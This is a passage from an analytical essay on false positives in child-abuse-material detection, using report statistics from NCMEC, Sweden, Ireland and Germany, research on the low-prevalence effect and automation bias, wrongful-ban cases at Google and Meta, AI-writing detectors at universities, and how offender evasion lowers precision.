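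In 2024 the same unit declined to open around 2,300 investigations because hackers had taken over the accounts of the people referred to it and posted abuse material. A prosecutor had to read each file before dropping it. This would have taken one prosecutor a third of a year at 15 minutes per file, or two prosecutors a full year at 95 minutes. The detection software had classified the pictures correctly, so a better classifier would not have saved any of this time.

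Sweden shows what happens when reports arrive faster than the police can deal with them. In 2023 it ran a national operation to clear all the unprioritised reports from NCMEC, some of which dated from as far back as 2018, according to the European Commission. The effect is visible in the Swedish Police's *Swedish report in accordance with Article 8 in the Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025):

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
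|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 16,800 | 22,592 | 23,834 |
| Police reports opened | 1,474 | 11,651 | 3,561 |
| Reports not considered a crime | 5,730 | 15,800 | 15,492 |
| Children identified | 3 | 28 | 118 |

The police processed more reports in 2023 than they received, because they were working through a backlog. They judged about two-thirds of the 2024 total not to be crimes. These may not all have been false flags, but each took someone's time. The number of identified children rose sharply in the same period. The statistics don't show how many of those children were identified from old reports, but any who were had waited up to five years.

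The time needed per report may also be growing. The European Commission found that reports of grooming concerning the EU rose from about 7,700 in 2022 to 106,000 in 2024, even as the total number of reports fell. To review a grooming report, an officer has to read a conversation, which takes longer than the few seconds needed to recognise a familiar picture.

### The CyberTipline

Most of these reports come from the CyberTipline, through which US companies must tell NCMEC about suspected CSAM they discover. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a Stanford Internet Observatory study of the CyberTipline, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people, including police, NCMEC staff and employees of online platforms. The Star's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline* (2024) quotes Grossman on reports about people who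 are plainly adults: "It drives law enforcement nuts." She blamed the threat of fines for failing to report known CSAM, which leads companies to report borderline material as well. One of the study's easier proposals was for companies to label widely shared memes so police could distinguish them from pictures that need investigating.

US law gives companies another reason to review files before reporting them. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that police had needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known CSAM, because no Google employee had viewed them. If a company skips the minute of review, investigators may therefore have to apply for a warrant.

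Since March 2024 NCMEC has let large platforms bundle reports about a single viral picture. Yiota Souras, who testified to Congress for NCMEC, linked this to the fall in reports from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, and noted that only Meta used the feature. The European Commission attributes part of the fall to messaging services moving to end-to-end encryption and stopping detection. The REPORT Act, a US law of 2024, tended to increase reports by requiring companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking too.

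NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025. More than 10% of those from companies had too little information to establish where the offence had happened. NCMEC escalated over 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. Even if every report were accurate, an officer searching all of them for those cases would still face a base rate problem.

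About 1.5 million of the reports, or 7%, had a link to generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon, and police could not act on any of those because Amazon supplied no location or suspect. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies mean different things when they tick the form's "Generative AI" box. Amazon's reports were about pictures and videos it had collected from the public web to train AI models.

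Amazon (2026) told the US Senate that it had reported 1,098,047 possible instances of CSAM in 2025 and that people reviewed them only afterwards. The reviewers confirmed 4,376, so the false discovery rate was 99.6%, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. Without the retracted reports, the number of reports linked to generative AI is about 400,000, which is six times the 2024 figure instead of 22 times.

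This is the closest real case to the imaginary classifier. Its precision was 0.4%. Amazon scanned "billions" of items, and if that means at least two billion, the false positive rate was at most about 1 in 1,800. Amazon was looking for known CSAM, so searching for listed files does not guarantee few errors. The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that the company had chosen an "over-inclusive threshold". That made sense for cleaning training data, since discarding an innocent picture does almost no harm, but using the same threshold for referrals was a mistake. Checking every flag for one minute would have taken ten people a year, while investigating each for an hour would have taken about 610.

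Many other tips were useless even though they weren't false. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises NCMEC's complaints about eight companies that together sent 81% of the year's reports. Only 4% of Grindr's reports included any location. TikTok routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation. Police said they could not act on over 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on, though they may be more likely to give feedback on bad reports.

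Investigators had complained for years about Meta's tips. Hughes (2026) reports in *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* that NCMEC's Fallon McNulty testified that about two-thirds of the US task forces for internet crimes against children had at one time declined to accept the tips because of their quality. She described memes reported over and over, and reports on hacked accounts that led only to the original owner. She also said Meta had improved over about the past two years.

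Meta (2026) disputed parts of NCMEC's criticism. It had agreed with NCMEC that lower-priority reports would not go straight to the task forces, but a coding error at NCMEC sent them there anyway. According to Meta, correcting the error reduced the non-CSAM reports reaching task forces by about 45%. Meta also described a classifier that estimates whether a user who claims to be an adult is really a child. Even a statistically sound estimate may be useless to an investigator who can't explain it to a judge, and Meta's reports had not explained this one well enough for police to get a judge's permission to request records. Meta has since added more of the conversation to its reports and a label for such cases.

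By August 2026 NCMEC considered the reporting of all eight companies "significantly improved", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon now has people confirm what it finds on the public web before reporting it. The committee's summary lists changes in procedure but doesn't give a new figure for the share of reports that police could act on, so the size of the improvement is still uncertain.

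### Why people miss rare targets

Even with enough reviewers, the accuracy of human review changes with the base rate. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in their 2005 paper *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Volunteers looked for a tool among other objects on a noisy background, a simplified version of luggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in the miss rate the *low-prevalence effect*.

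Some researchers suspected that people miss rare targets more often because they get used to pressing the "no" key and press it before they can stop themselves. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let volunteers correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. But when Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe tried this in 2009 with more complicated pictures resembling luggage X-rays, people still often missed rare targets.

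The effect also occurs among experts at work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it into a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. In their 2013 paper, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, they reported that radiologists missed 30% of these cancers during screening, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same cases in a session where half showed cancer.

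Wolfe and colleagues attributed the effect mainly to a shift in people's threshold for saying yes, not to poorer eyesight or understanding. Such a shift can be reasonable, since the decision rule in the previous section also requires stronger evidence when violations are rarer. The shift becomes a problem when a miss is much worse than a false alarm and reviewers don't account for that. Reviewers of the imaginary classifier's flags would find a real violation about once in 411 pictures, which is rarer than in any of these experiments. If they missed 30% of these violations, the sensitivity of the whole system would fall from 90% to 63%.

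Deciding whether a picture is illegal differs from finding a small object in a cluttered one, and rarity can also have the opposite effect. In 2018, David Levari and colleagues reported that when they showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and made the blue ones rarer, people began calling purplish dots blue. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. In 2021, Wenxuan Lyu, Levari, Wolfe and colleagues found that the direction of the effect depended largely on feedback. As targets became rarer, people who were told after every answer whether they were right became less willing to call something a target, while people who were never told became more willing.

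Moderators seldom find out what became of a report, so they may well confirm too many borderline pictures, though their errors may not all go that way. A company can measure both wrong confirmations and wrong dismissals by adding pictures with known answers to the queue. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a good threshold when targets became rare again. The drawback for CSAM is that this practice means showing reviewers more abuse.

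The work already harms many of the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by US moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health, in some cases causing post-traumatic stress disorder. Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed moderators for a 2024 study and found moderate to severe psychological distress in more than a quarter, with more distress among those who saw disturbing material more often. Better precision increases how much abuse reviewers see per hour. At a minute per flag, a reviewer of the imaginary classifier's output would see roughly one abuse picture a day, while a reviewer of accurate hash matches would see almost nothing but abuse pictures.

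### Deferring to the computer

A reviewer is also a weaker check if the classifier's verdict influences their own. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students on a simulated flight task in 1999. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

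Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

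Reviewers are most likely to defer to a classifier they have learned to trust. Google's reviewers confirm nearly all of its hash matches, so innocent pictures are the rare cases they need to catch. Deference and the low-prevalence effect would both lead them to overlook these pictures, so Google's published false discovery rate could be too low. When a classifier is nearly always wrong, reviewers may learn to dismiss its flags without looking properly, as Axelsson expected of his security officer. Companies can reduce deference by hiding the score and mixing in unflagged pictures, but using unflagged pictures means opening messages that nothing has flagged.

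### AI models as first reviewers

An AI model that can interpret pictures and text could cheaply screen each flag first and pass only the plausible ones to human reviewers. *AI vs. Human Moderators*, a 2025 study by Adi Levi and colleagues, compared the two on 1,500 videos that advertisers might want to avoid. Human review cost $974, and the cheaper models cost under $30. On a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, where 1 is perfect, the people scored 0.98 and the best models 0.91. At those prices, reviewing 9.6 million flags would cost about $6 million with people and under $200,000 with one of the cheaper models. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap in accuracy, but videos unsuitable for advertisers are far more common than CSAM, so neither score would apply to a search for something so rare.

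Breast screening offers stronger evidence on rare targets. In a Swedish trial, Veronica Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary screening, with two radiologists per mammogram, or to screening in which software chose which mammograms needed a second radiologist. In their 2025 results, the software group had 44% fewer readings and 29% more cancers found, with almost the same rate of false positives. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, whereas a model that saves a company most of its review time would have to dismiss flags without human review.

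How much a model helps depends on how much likelier it is to pass on a real flag than an innocent one. Its results on ordinary pictures don't supply that likelihood ratio, because the flagged pictures are the ones that confused the first classifier. Suppose a model passes on 95% of the real flags:

| Innocent flags the model passes on | Likelihood ratio | Flags left for people | Reviewers at one minute each |
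|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 980,000 | 9 |
| 30% | 3.2 | 2.9 million | 27 |
| 90% | 1.06 | 8.7 million | 80 |

The model discards 1,170 real pictures in every row. In the top row, using it cuts the company's staff from about 90 to nine. In the bottom row, the model makes most of the same mistakes as the classifier, so it saves only a tenth of the work.

Buying the second model from a different company may not be enough to keep it from sharing the first model's errors. In the 2025 paper *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when their developers and architectures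 differed. The questions were mostly multiple-choice, so the 60% figure may not apply to photographs. The finding is still a good reason to measure the overlap, which takes only a few thousand flags that people have already checked.

Finding the real cases that the model wrongly dismisses is harder. In the top row of the table, the model closes about 8.6 million flags, of which 1,170 are real, or one in 7,400. A random sample of 10,000 closed flags would contain one or two real ones on average, and an auditor might miss them after looking at thousands of innocent pictures.

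## From a false flag to a wrongful accusation

The calculations so far have divided items into violations and innocent items. But an accusation concerns a person, and it can be wrong even when the classifier and the reviewer are both right about the picture. Critics and companies use "false positive" for at least four different errors:

| Error | What went wrong | Example | What could reveal it |
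|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong content | The picture is not CSAM | A father's photograph for a doctor | The messages sent with the picture |
| Lawful content | The picture breaks the company's rules or US law, but is legal where the person lives | Two 16-year-olds in Germany with private pictures of each other | Someone who knows the local law |
| No guilty intent | The picture is illegal, but the person meant no harm or didn't know they had it | Someone who forwards a clip in outrage | The caption and the conversation |
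| Wrong person | The picture is illegal, but somebody else posted it | A hacked account | Login records |

A more accurate classifier mainly reduces wrong-content errors.

### Photographs for the doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Two days after he took the photographs, Google disabled his account. Its classifier had flagged them; they were new, so they could not have matched a list of known abuse images. Kashmir Hill told his story in the *New York Times* in August 2022, calling him only Mark.

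Human reviewers did not correct the false flag. Google's head of child safety operations told Hill that the company's reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures. They were judging a close-up of a child's genitals without having seen the nurse's request. Mark appealed and explained the infection, but Google rejected the appeal.

He lost his email, his contacts and years of family photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile provider. San Francisco police obtained warrants for his Google data and his internet records, and the investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He had tried to contact Mark, but the phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December 2021. (Computer Weekly's *Proposals for scanning encrypted messages should be cut from Online Safety Bill* describes a visit from the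 police, which is not how Hill told it.)

Hill found a second father, in Texas, who had photographed his son's infection at a paediatrician's request that same month. Police cleared him too. Google stood by its decisions in both cases and did not restore either account.

### Lawful pictures and thoughtless sharing

Definitions of CSAM differ between countries. US federal law treats sexually explicit pictures of anyone under 18 as child pornography. German law has a separate offence for pictures of 14- to 17-year-olds, but exempts people who made them only for their own use and with the consent of those shown. An American company may therefore have to report a picture that two German teenagers are allowed to keep. Sweden gave the European Commission a similar explanation for why it opens fewer cases than the number of reports it receives.

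People also share illegal material for reasons that have nothing to do with sexual interest in children. EDRi cites a review in which Meta examined 150 accounts it had reported to NCMEC and estimated that 75% had not intended to harm a child. They had shared the material out of outrage, for example, or as a bad joke. The sample is small, but Meta also found that copies of six videos made up half of the child-exploitation content it reported in October and November 2020, which suggests that people were passing on a few notorious clips.

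Whether such a report is an error depends on its purpose. German law generally punishes possession only if it is intentional, so someone whose phone saved a picture from a group chat without their knowledge should not be liable. But a person can act with legal intent without meaning harm, so someone who forwards a shocking clip to warn other parents may well have committed a crime. Aktion-tu-was, a German police campaign, warns that people can become liable by receiving such pictures in a group chat. It reports 30,813 suspects in 2024 for offences involving child abuse material and the internet or digital devices. Of these, 13,353, or 43%, were under 18, and 6,047 were under 14, too young to be prosecuted in Germany.

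A report about a 13-year-old who forwarded a clip is correct about both the clip and the sender. It may help if it leads to a talk with the parents. But the 13-year-old is not the kind of offender most people imagine when they hear how many reports a scanning system produces.

### Hacked accounts

The clearest large group of wrong-person errors is the roughly 2,300 hacked-account cases that prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia declined to investigate in 2024. Wilde attributes this figure to Markus Hartmann, who heads their unit. The unit completed about six times as many investigations the following year.

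Athenia Rodney had a similar experience with the accounts of JuneteenthNY, a group she has run for 17 years. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), citing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Meta deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material when hackers had actually seized them. Rodney sent Meta her identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper stepped in.

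The evidence that would clear someone whose account was hacked is usually in the company's records. A login from a new device in another country, followed by a changed password and a burst of illegal uploads, looks very different from the owner's normal use. If companies included these details in their reports, a prosecutor could recognise many hacked accounts in minutes. The same details would also help prosecutors rebut a guilty person who falsely blames a hacker.

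### What the Irish police counted

Police statistics mix these errors together. The most detailed breakdown comes from Ireland, where the national police answered written questions from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group. ICCL's *An Garda Síochána unlawfully retains files on innocent people* (2022) reproduces the answers. In 2020 the police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC. The last column is an interpretation, since the police did not define most of their terms.

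| Police category | Referrals | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable | 409 | Worth investigating |
| Child abuse material | 852 | Correct about the content |
| IP address could not be progressed | 940 | No usable lead; content unknown |
| Below the threshold | 606 | Perhaps lawful content |
| Age undetermined | 506 | Nobody could tell whether it was illegal |
| Not child abuse material | 471 | Wrong content |
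| Viral | 333 | Perhaps no guilty intent |
| Self-generated | 75 | Perhaps a young person's own picture |

The police also listed 51 "adult" referrals. Without them, the eight categories add up to exactly 4,192, so the 51 were probably already counted in one of the others, most likely the 471. The sum also suggests that the police counted the 409 actionable referrals separately from the 852. If so, it would be wrong to conclude that only 852 referrals, or 20%, contained abuse material.

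Confirmed wrong-content errors make up 11% of the total. The police gave children playing on a beach as one example. If everything "below the threshold" or of undetermined age was also lawful, the share rises to 38%. EDRi cites the 11% as evidence of many false positives and adds that less than 10% of the referrals were actionable. The second figure is much weaker evidence against the scanning, because a referral with a useless IP address may contain a real picture of abuse. None of the categories covers hacked accounts.

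The Irish Examiner's *Only a fraction of child sex abuse images reported are investigated* counts 160 investigations in a year with over 9,000 reports, and takes the low number as a sign that the police do too little. Without knowing why the police dropped the rest, we can't tell whether that is right or whether many of the reports were false flags.

The Irish police kept the email address, screen name and IP address from every referral, including those about innocent pictures, so people stayed on file after being cleared. The police's data protection unit advised that there might be no legal basis for this when the pictures were clearly innocent. According to RTÉ, the police defended the practice.

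### Germany's 48%

Germany's figures are far larger but are split into fewer categories. In a joint press release, the interior ministry, the federal police (BKA) and the government's commissioner on child abuse reported that the BKA received 205,728 referrals from NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The other 99,375, or 48%, were not. For 2023, a Bundestag paper (2025) gives 89,336 relevant referrals, about half of the 180,287 that Germany reported to the European Commission.

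The share had hardly changed by June 2026, when *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reported that about half of the referrals were irrelevant. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, called the irrelevant referrals false reports that intrude on the intimate lives of minors. Supporters of scanning can point to over 100,000 reports of crimes in a year in the same table.

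The 48% combines misidentified content with lawful content, and the BKA does not publish the share of each. Counting a picture as a software error would be unfair if the software identified it correctly and US law obliged the company to report it.

The 52% measures criminally relevant referrals, not guilty people. A referral can be relevant because the picture is illegal, even if a hacker posted it or a 13-year-old forwarded it as a joke. When the figures were presented, the BKA's president said the agency had forwarded cases to state authorities about 16,000 times, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. That is 15% of the relevant referrals. Some of the gap may come from missing leads or from several referrals about one person, but the figures do not show how much.

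### The prosecutor's fallacy

Once an accusation reaches an official, the base-rate fallacy can take the form of the *prosecutor's fallacy*, which psychologists William Thompson and Edward Schumann named in 1987. This means confusing the probability of the evidence if a person is innocent with the probability that the person is innocent, given the evidence.

Suppose a system scans 50 million people in a year, of whom 5,000 share CSAM, and it flags 90% of those 5,000 but only one in 100,000 innocent people. It flags 4,500 offenders and about 500 innocent people, so the chance that a flagged person is innocent is 10%. A prosecutor might confuse this with the false positive rate and tell a court that the chance is one in 100,000, which is too low by a factor of 10,000. With 500 offenders instead of 5,000, the chance that a flagged person is innocent would be 53%.

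Thompson and Schumann described a corresponding mistake by the defence. A lawyer might argue that the flag is worthless because the system flags 500 innocent people and the client could be any of them. But in the first example, the flag raised the probability of guilt from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10. That is powerful evidence, though a 10% chance of innocence is far too high to convict someone on the flag alone.

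In a subtler version, people compare guilt with only one innocent explanation and find that explanation too unlikely to believe. In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons after a paediatrician testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. His figure assumed, without justification, that the deaths were independent. Even with a correct figure, the jury would have needed to compare it with the chance that a mother murders two babies, which is also tiny. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2003.

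The same reasoning applies to hacked accounts. Suppose that in one year hackers post abuse pictures from 1,500 of a service's 100 million accounts, while 10,000 owners post such pictures themselves. Then 13% of the 11,500 accounts that posted abuse pictures have innocent owners. Hacking still sounds like a far-fetched explanation in any one case, because the chance of a particular account being hacked in this way is only 1 in 67,000.

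### Meta's bans for child exploitation

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Instagram and Facebook, many of them for child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC. In the cases described in the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, Meta never told users which post had broken its rules. A 21-year-old in Texas guessed that a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops had caused her ban. Meta restored her account about seven hours after the BBC asked about it.

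A former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May and spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and confirmed the ban. At the end of July, Instagram apologised and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about his experience, the company banned him again, this time from Facebook as well. He was afraid the police would come to his door.

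That fear had some basis. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) counts over 2 million reports to NCMEC from its platforms that quarter. Meta has not published how many people it reported and later reinstated.

Meta admitted to a technical problem with bans of Facebook Groups in June 2025 but denied a wider problem with accounts. It has conceded individual mistakes, often after a journalist contacted it. *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* (Woodrow, 2025) describes a children's gym in California that lost its business accounts during a crackdown in which Meta removed some 600,000 accounts. After the broadcaster inquired, Meta restored accounts and admitted that the bans were errors. A classifier's errors would cluster on users such as a business that posts pictures of children doing gymnastics.

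Both sides' claims could be true. MediaPost's *Meta* reports that Meta removed over 4 million violating accounts in 2025. If 99% of those removals were right, 40,000 were wrong. We can't infer the error rate from the number of complaints, because some people who complained had broken the rules or lost their accounts for other reasons, and other users never complained publicly.

The complaints have continued. The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions, received more than 750 public comments on its first case about a permanent ban. The board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld that ban, which was for threats against a journalist. But many commenters said Meta had banned them for child exploitation although they had posted nothing like it, and others said strangers had taken over their accounts. In July 2026 Meta's spokesman told the *New York Times* that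 the company's new AI tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations, Constantin reports. The spokesman did not give an error rate for the tools or the staff, so the tools might be wrong about one ban in a thousand or one in ten.

According to *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), by late October Meta was still disabling the accounts of individuals and organisations without clear reasons.

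### AI-writing detectors at universities

Universities have had the same problem with programs that detect AI-written essays, although AI-written essays have a much higher base rate. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, has claimed a false positive rate below 1%. When Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, it said it had submitted 75,000 papers to the company the year before, so even a 1% rate could mean 750 wrongly flagged papers.

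Suppose students used AI to write one in ten of those papers and the detector caught 85% of the AI-written ones. It would flag 6,375 AI-written papers and 675 that students wrote themselves, for a precision of 90%. That would be very good for a CSAM classifier, but 675 students could still face a false accusation. If only one paper in a hundred were AI-written, precision would drop to 46%. A lecturer who tells a student "the detector is 99% accurate, so you almost certainly cheated" commits the prosecutor's fallacy in either case, though the mistake is much worse in the second.

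The risk to a student also grows with each essay. If errors are independent, a student who honestly writes 20 essays a year has an 18% chance of at least one false flag in the first year and 45% over three years. But the errors probably cluster, as they do with family photographs, and a lecturer may take a second flag as confirmation of the first.

Early detectors wrongly flagged non-native English writers far more often than native ones. *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. They were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. Many of the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a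 second language tend to use more common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary sound more native, the false positive rate fell to 12%.

Those results are now out of date. Yang Jiang and colleagues at the testing company ETS reported in 2024 that detectors they had built for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. Turnitin's own 2023 test found false positive rates of 1.4% for English learners and 1.3% for native speakers on longer texts. The best detector that Jabarian and Imas tested would wrongly flag only about 34 of Vanderbilt's 67,500 honest papers, though their tests did not include student essays.

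Even with a better detector, it would still be unclear what an accused student should do. Unlike a flagged picture of a flower, which a reviewer can recognise on sight, a plain paragraph doesn't show who wrote it. The other three errors also have equivalents here: the course may allow the AI help that the detector found, the student may not have realised that a grammar tool counted as AI, or a partner may have written that part of a group project.

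The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university called the figures substantially overstated, but confirmed that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating. Some students had to hand over handwritten notes and internet search histories to show that they had done their own work. One nursing student waited six months to be cleared, with "results withheld" on her transcript while she was applying for jobs. The university stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

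The one-quarter figure is not the detector's false discovery rate. Staff may have dismissed some cases because they couldn't prove them, and some innocent students may have accepted a penalty to end the process.

### Notice, reasons, appeals and delay

The simplest remedy is to tell people what they are accused of. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to give reasons when they suspend an account, including the facts they relied on and whether they used automation. Ryan could not rebut an accusation about a post that nobody would identify. A company can't send a suspected abuse picture to the user, but it can give the date, the conversation and a short description. That would be enough for a father to recognise the photograph he took for the nurse, or for the owner of a hacked account to say she was asleep when someone uploaded the file.

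Notice warns real offenders, who may then destroy evidence. This usual objection justifies silence while police are preparing a search, but it is weak once the company has closed the account, because the closure also warns them.

Rules that require platforms to give reasons still have to be enforced. InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026) reports that the German regulator received over 2,000 complaints under the Act in 2025, most commonly about restrictions without proper justification. Users in the EU can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, usually at little cost, but its decisions do not bind the company.

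An appeal to a person helps only if that person learns something new. A moderator who sees the same photograph without its context is likely to repeat the first moderator's mistake, as may have happened to Ryan. The Oversight Board recommends letting users give written reasons and prioritizing human review in borderline cases. It also suggests that a temporary suspension can be fairer than a permanent ban when there are mitigating circumstances, but Meta has no temporary suspension for serious violations. Meta seems to be moving away from human appeals. It said in March 2026 that AI would do more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals, and it later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did that work, according to Constantin.

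Delay before referral is the hardest remedy to assess. A day's wait is useful only if the company uses it to find out more, such as by checking logins or asking the user for an explanation, and it could leave a child with an abuser for another day. US law requires companies to report apparent CSAM as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it, so they cannot wait for an appeal to finish. A reasonable compromise is to immediately report anything that suggests a child is in danger, and to check the login records before reporting a widely shared clip from an account whose behaviour has suddenly changed. That check takes a computer a few seconds.

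Corrections also need to reach everyone who received the accusation. San Francisco police cleared Mark, but he did not get his Google account back, and the Irish police kept records on people whose pictures they knew were innocent. Requiring the police to tell the company when they clear a user, and requiring the company to then reconsider the ban, would take little work compared with the original investigation.

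### Why few successful appeals do not prove few errors

Companies often point to the small number of bans they reverse. Ignoring guilty people who win their appeals, that number depends on three things:

overturn rate = share of actions that were wrong × share of wronged users who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

If 2% of actions are wrong, 10% of the wronged users appeal and 60% of those appeals succeed, the overturn rate is 0.12%, which is what Meta published for 2024. The overturn rate is also 0.12% if 0.15% of actions are wrong, 90% of the wronged users appeal and 90% of those appeals succeed. The true error rates in these two examples differ by a factor of 13.

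Innocent people have many reasons not to appeal. They may not know what the accusation refers to, may be too ashamed to discuss it, or may find it easier to open a new account. A lawyer may advise someone who fears a police investigation to say nothing. If the appeals process is as unreliable as the ban, those who do appeal will often lose.

Yubo's figures show how unstable this measure is. The European Commission records 1,159 complaints from EU users in 2023, after which Yubo restored about 50 accounts. In 2024 there were 31 complaints and Yubo restored no accounts. Its child-safety cases fell by only 42%, so the 97% drop in complaints is probably due more to changes in how people complained, or how Yubo counted complaints, than to changes in how often Yubo was wrong.

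In 2024, Google's reviewers rejected 0.54% of the flags from hash matching. But Google reported 503 accounts to NCMEC and reinstated 19 after appeals. If it suspended about as many accounts as it reported, it reversed 3.8% of its suspensions, seven times the published error rate, even though reviewers had already checked the flags. Some of the reinstated accounts may have been hacked, or belonged to people who shared something without understanding what it was. Google's published rate would not count either case as an error.

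Random sampling would work for bans as it does for flags, provided that independent reviewers also saw the surrounding messages and the login records. A sample of 1,000 bans would be enough to tell an error rate of 0.15% from one of 2%. The reviewers would also have to ask the users for their side, because the nurse's request may be on someone else's phone.

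## How evasion changes the balance of errors

The calculations so far assume that people send the same things whether or not anyone is scanning. That is roughly true of innocent people, since a father who sends a holiday photograph has no idea that a classifier might flag it. But offenders have a reason to find out what a service scans and avoid it. When they succeed, the service gets fewer true flags but about as many false ones, so a larger share of its flags is false.

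### Half the true flags, all the false ones

Suppose that a share e of offenders avoid detection, and that the classifier would otherwise have flagged them as often as the rest. The formula for precision becomes:

precision = (1 − e)·s·b / ((1 − e)·s·b + f·(1 − b))

In the odds form, evasion simply multiplies the odds that a flag is right by 1 − e.

The imaginary classifier from the first section produced 23,400 true flags and 9.6 million false ones. If half the offenders evade it, true flags fall to 11,700 while false flags stay at 9.6 million. Precision falls from 0.24% to 0.12%, and reviewers open about 820 innocent pictures for every offending one, up from 410. At a minute per flag, they need almost 14 hours to find one offending picture, up from about seven. The company spends about as much on review as before, and strangers open about as many family photographs, for half the benefit.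 Under the decision rule, acting on every flag would now make sense only if a miss were more than 820 times as bad as a false alarm.

When precision starts out high, evasion hardly affects it. Google's reviewers confirmed 1,824 of 1,834 hash matches in 2024. If evasion had removed half of those true matches, precision would have fallen only from 99.5% to 98.9%. A company that tracks only its false discovery rate could therefore lose half its detections to evasion without noticing.

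### Careless and determined offenders

Offenders don't all take the same precautions. Suppose that careless offenders send 80% of the 26,000 violations and determined ones send the rest, and that the classifier is far better at catching the careless:

| Offenders | Violations | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 20,800 | 19,760 | 95% |
| Determined | 5,200 | 520 | 10% |
| All | 26,000 | 20,280 | 78% |

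Determined offenders send a fifth of the violations but account for only 2.6% of the true flags, because the classifier catches only 10% of the violations they send. If the company builds its next test set from the material it has caught, almost all of that set will come from careless offenders, and the company will measure a sensitivity of about 93% when the real figure is 78%.

Police files have the same bias. *A Peek into Their Mind?* (Paquette and Fortin, 2021) analysed the cases of 137 men in Quebec convicted of offences involving abuse material or luring children online. Only 12.4% had used encryption, and 1.5% had used a proxy or Tor, which hide a user's location. This could mean that few offenders take precautions, or that those who do are seldom caught. The cases date from 2006 to 2017, before some of the largest messaging services encrypted everything by default.

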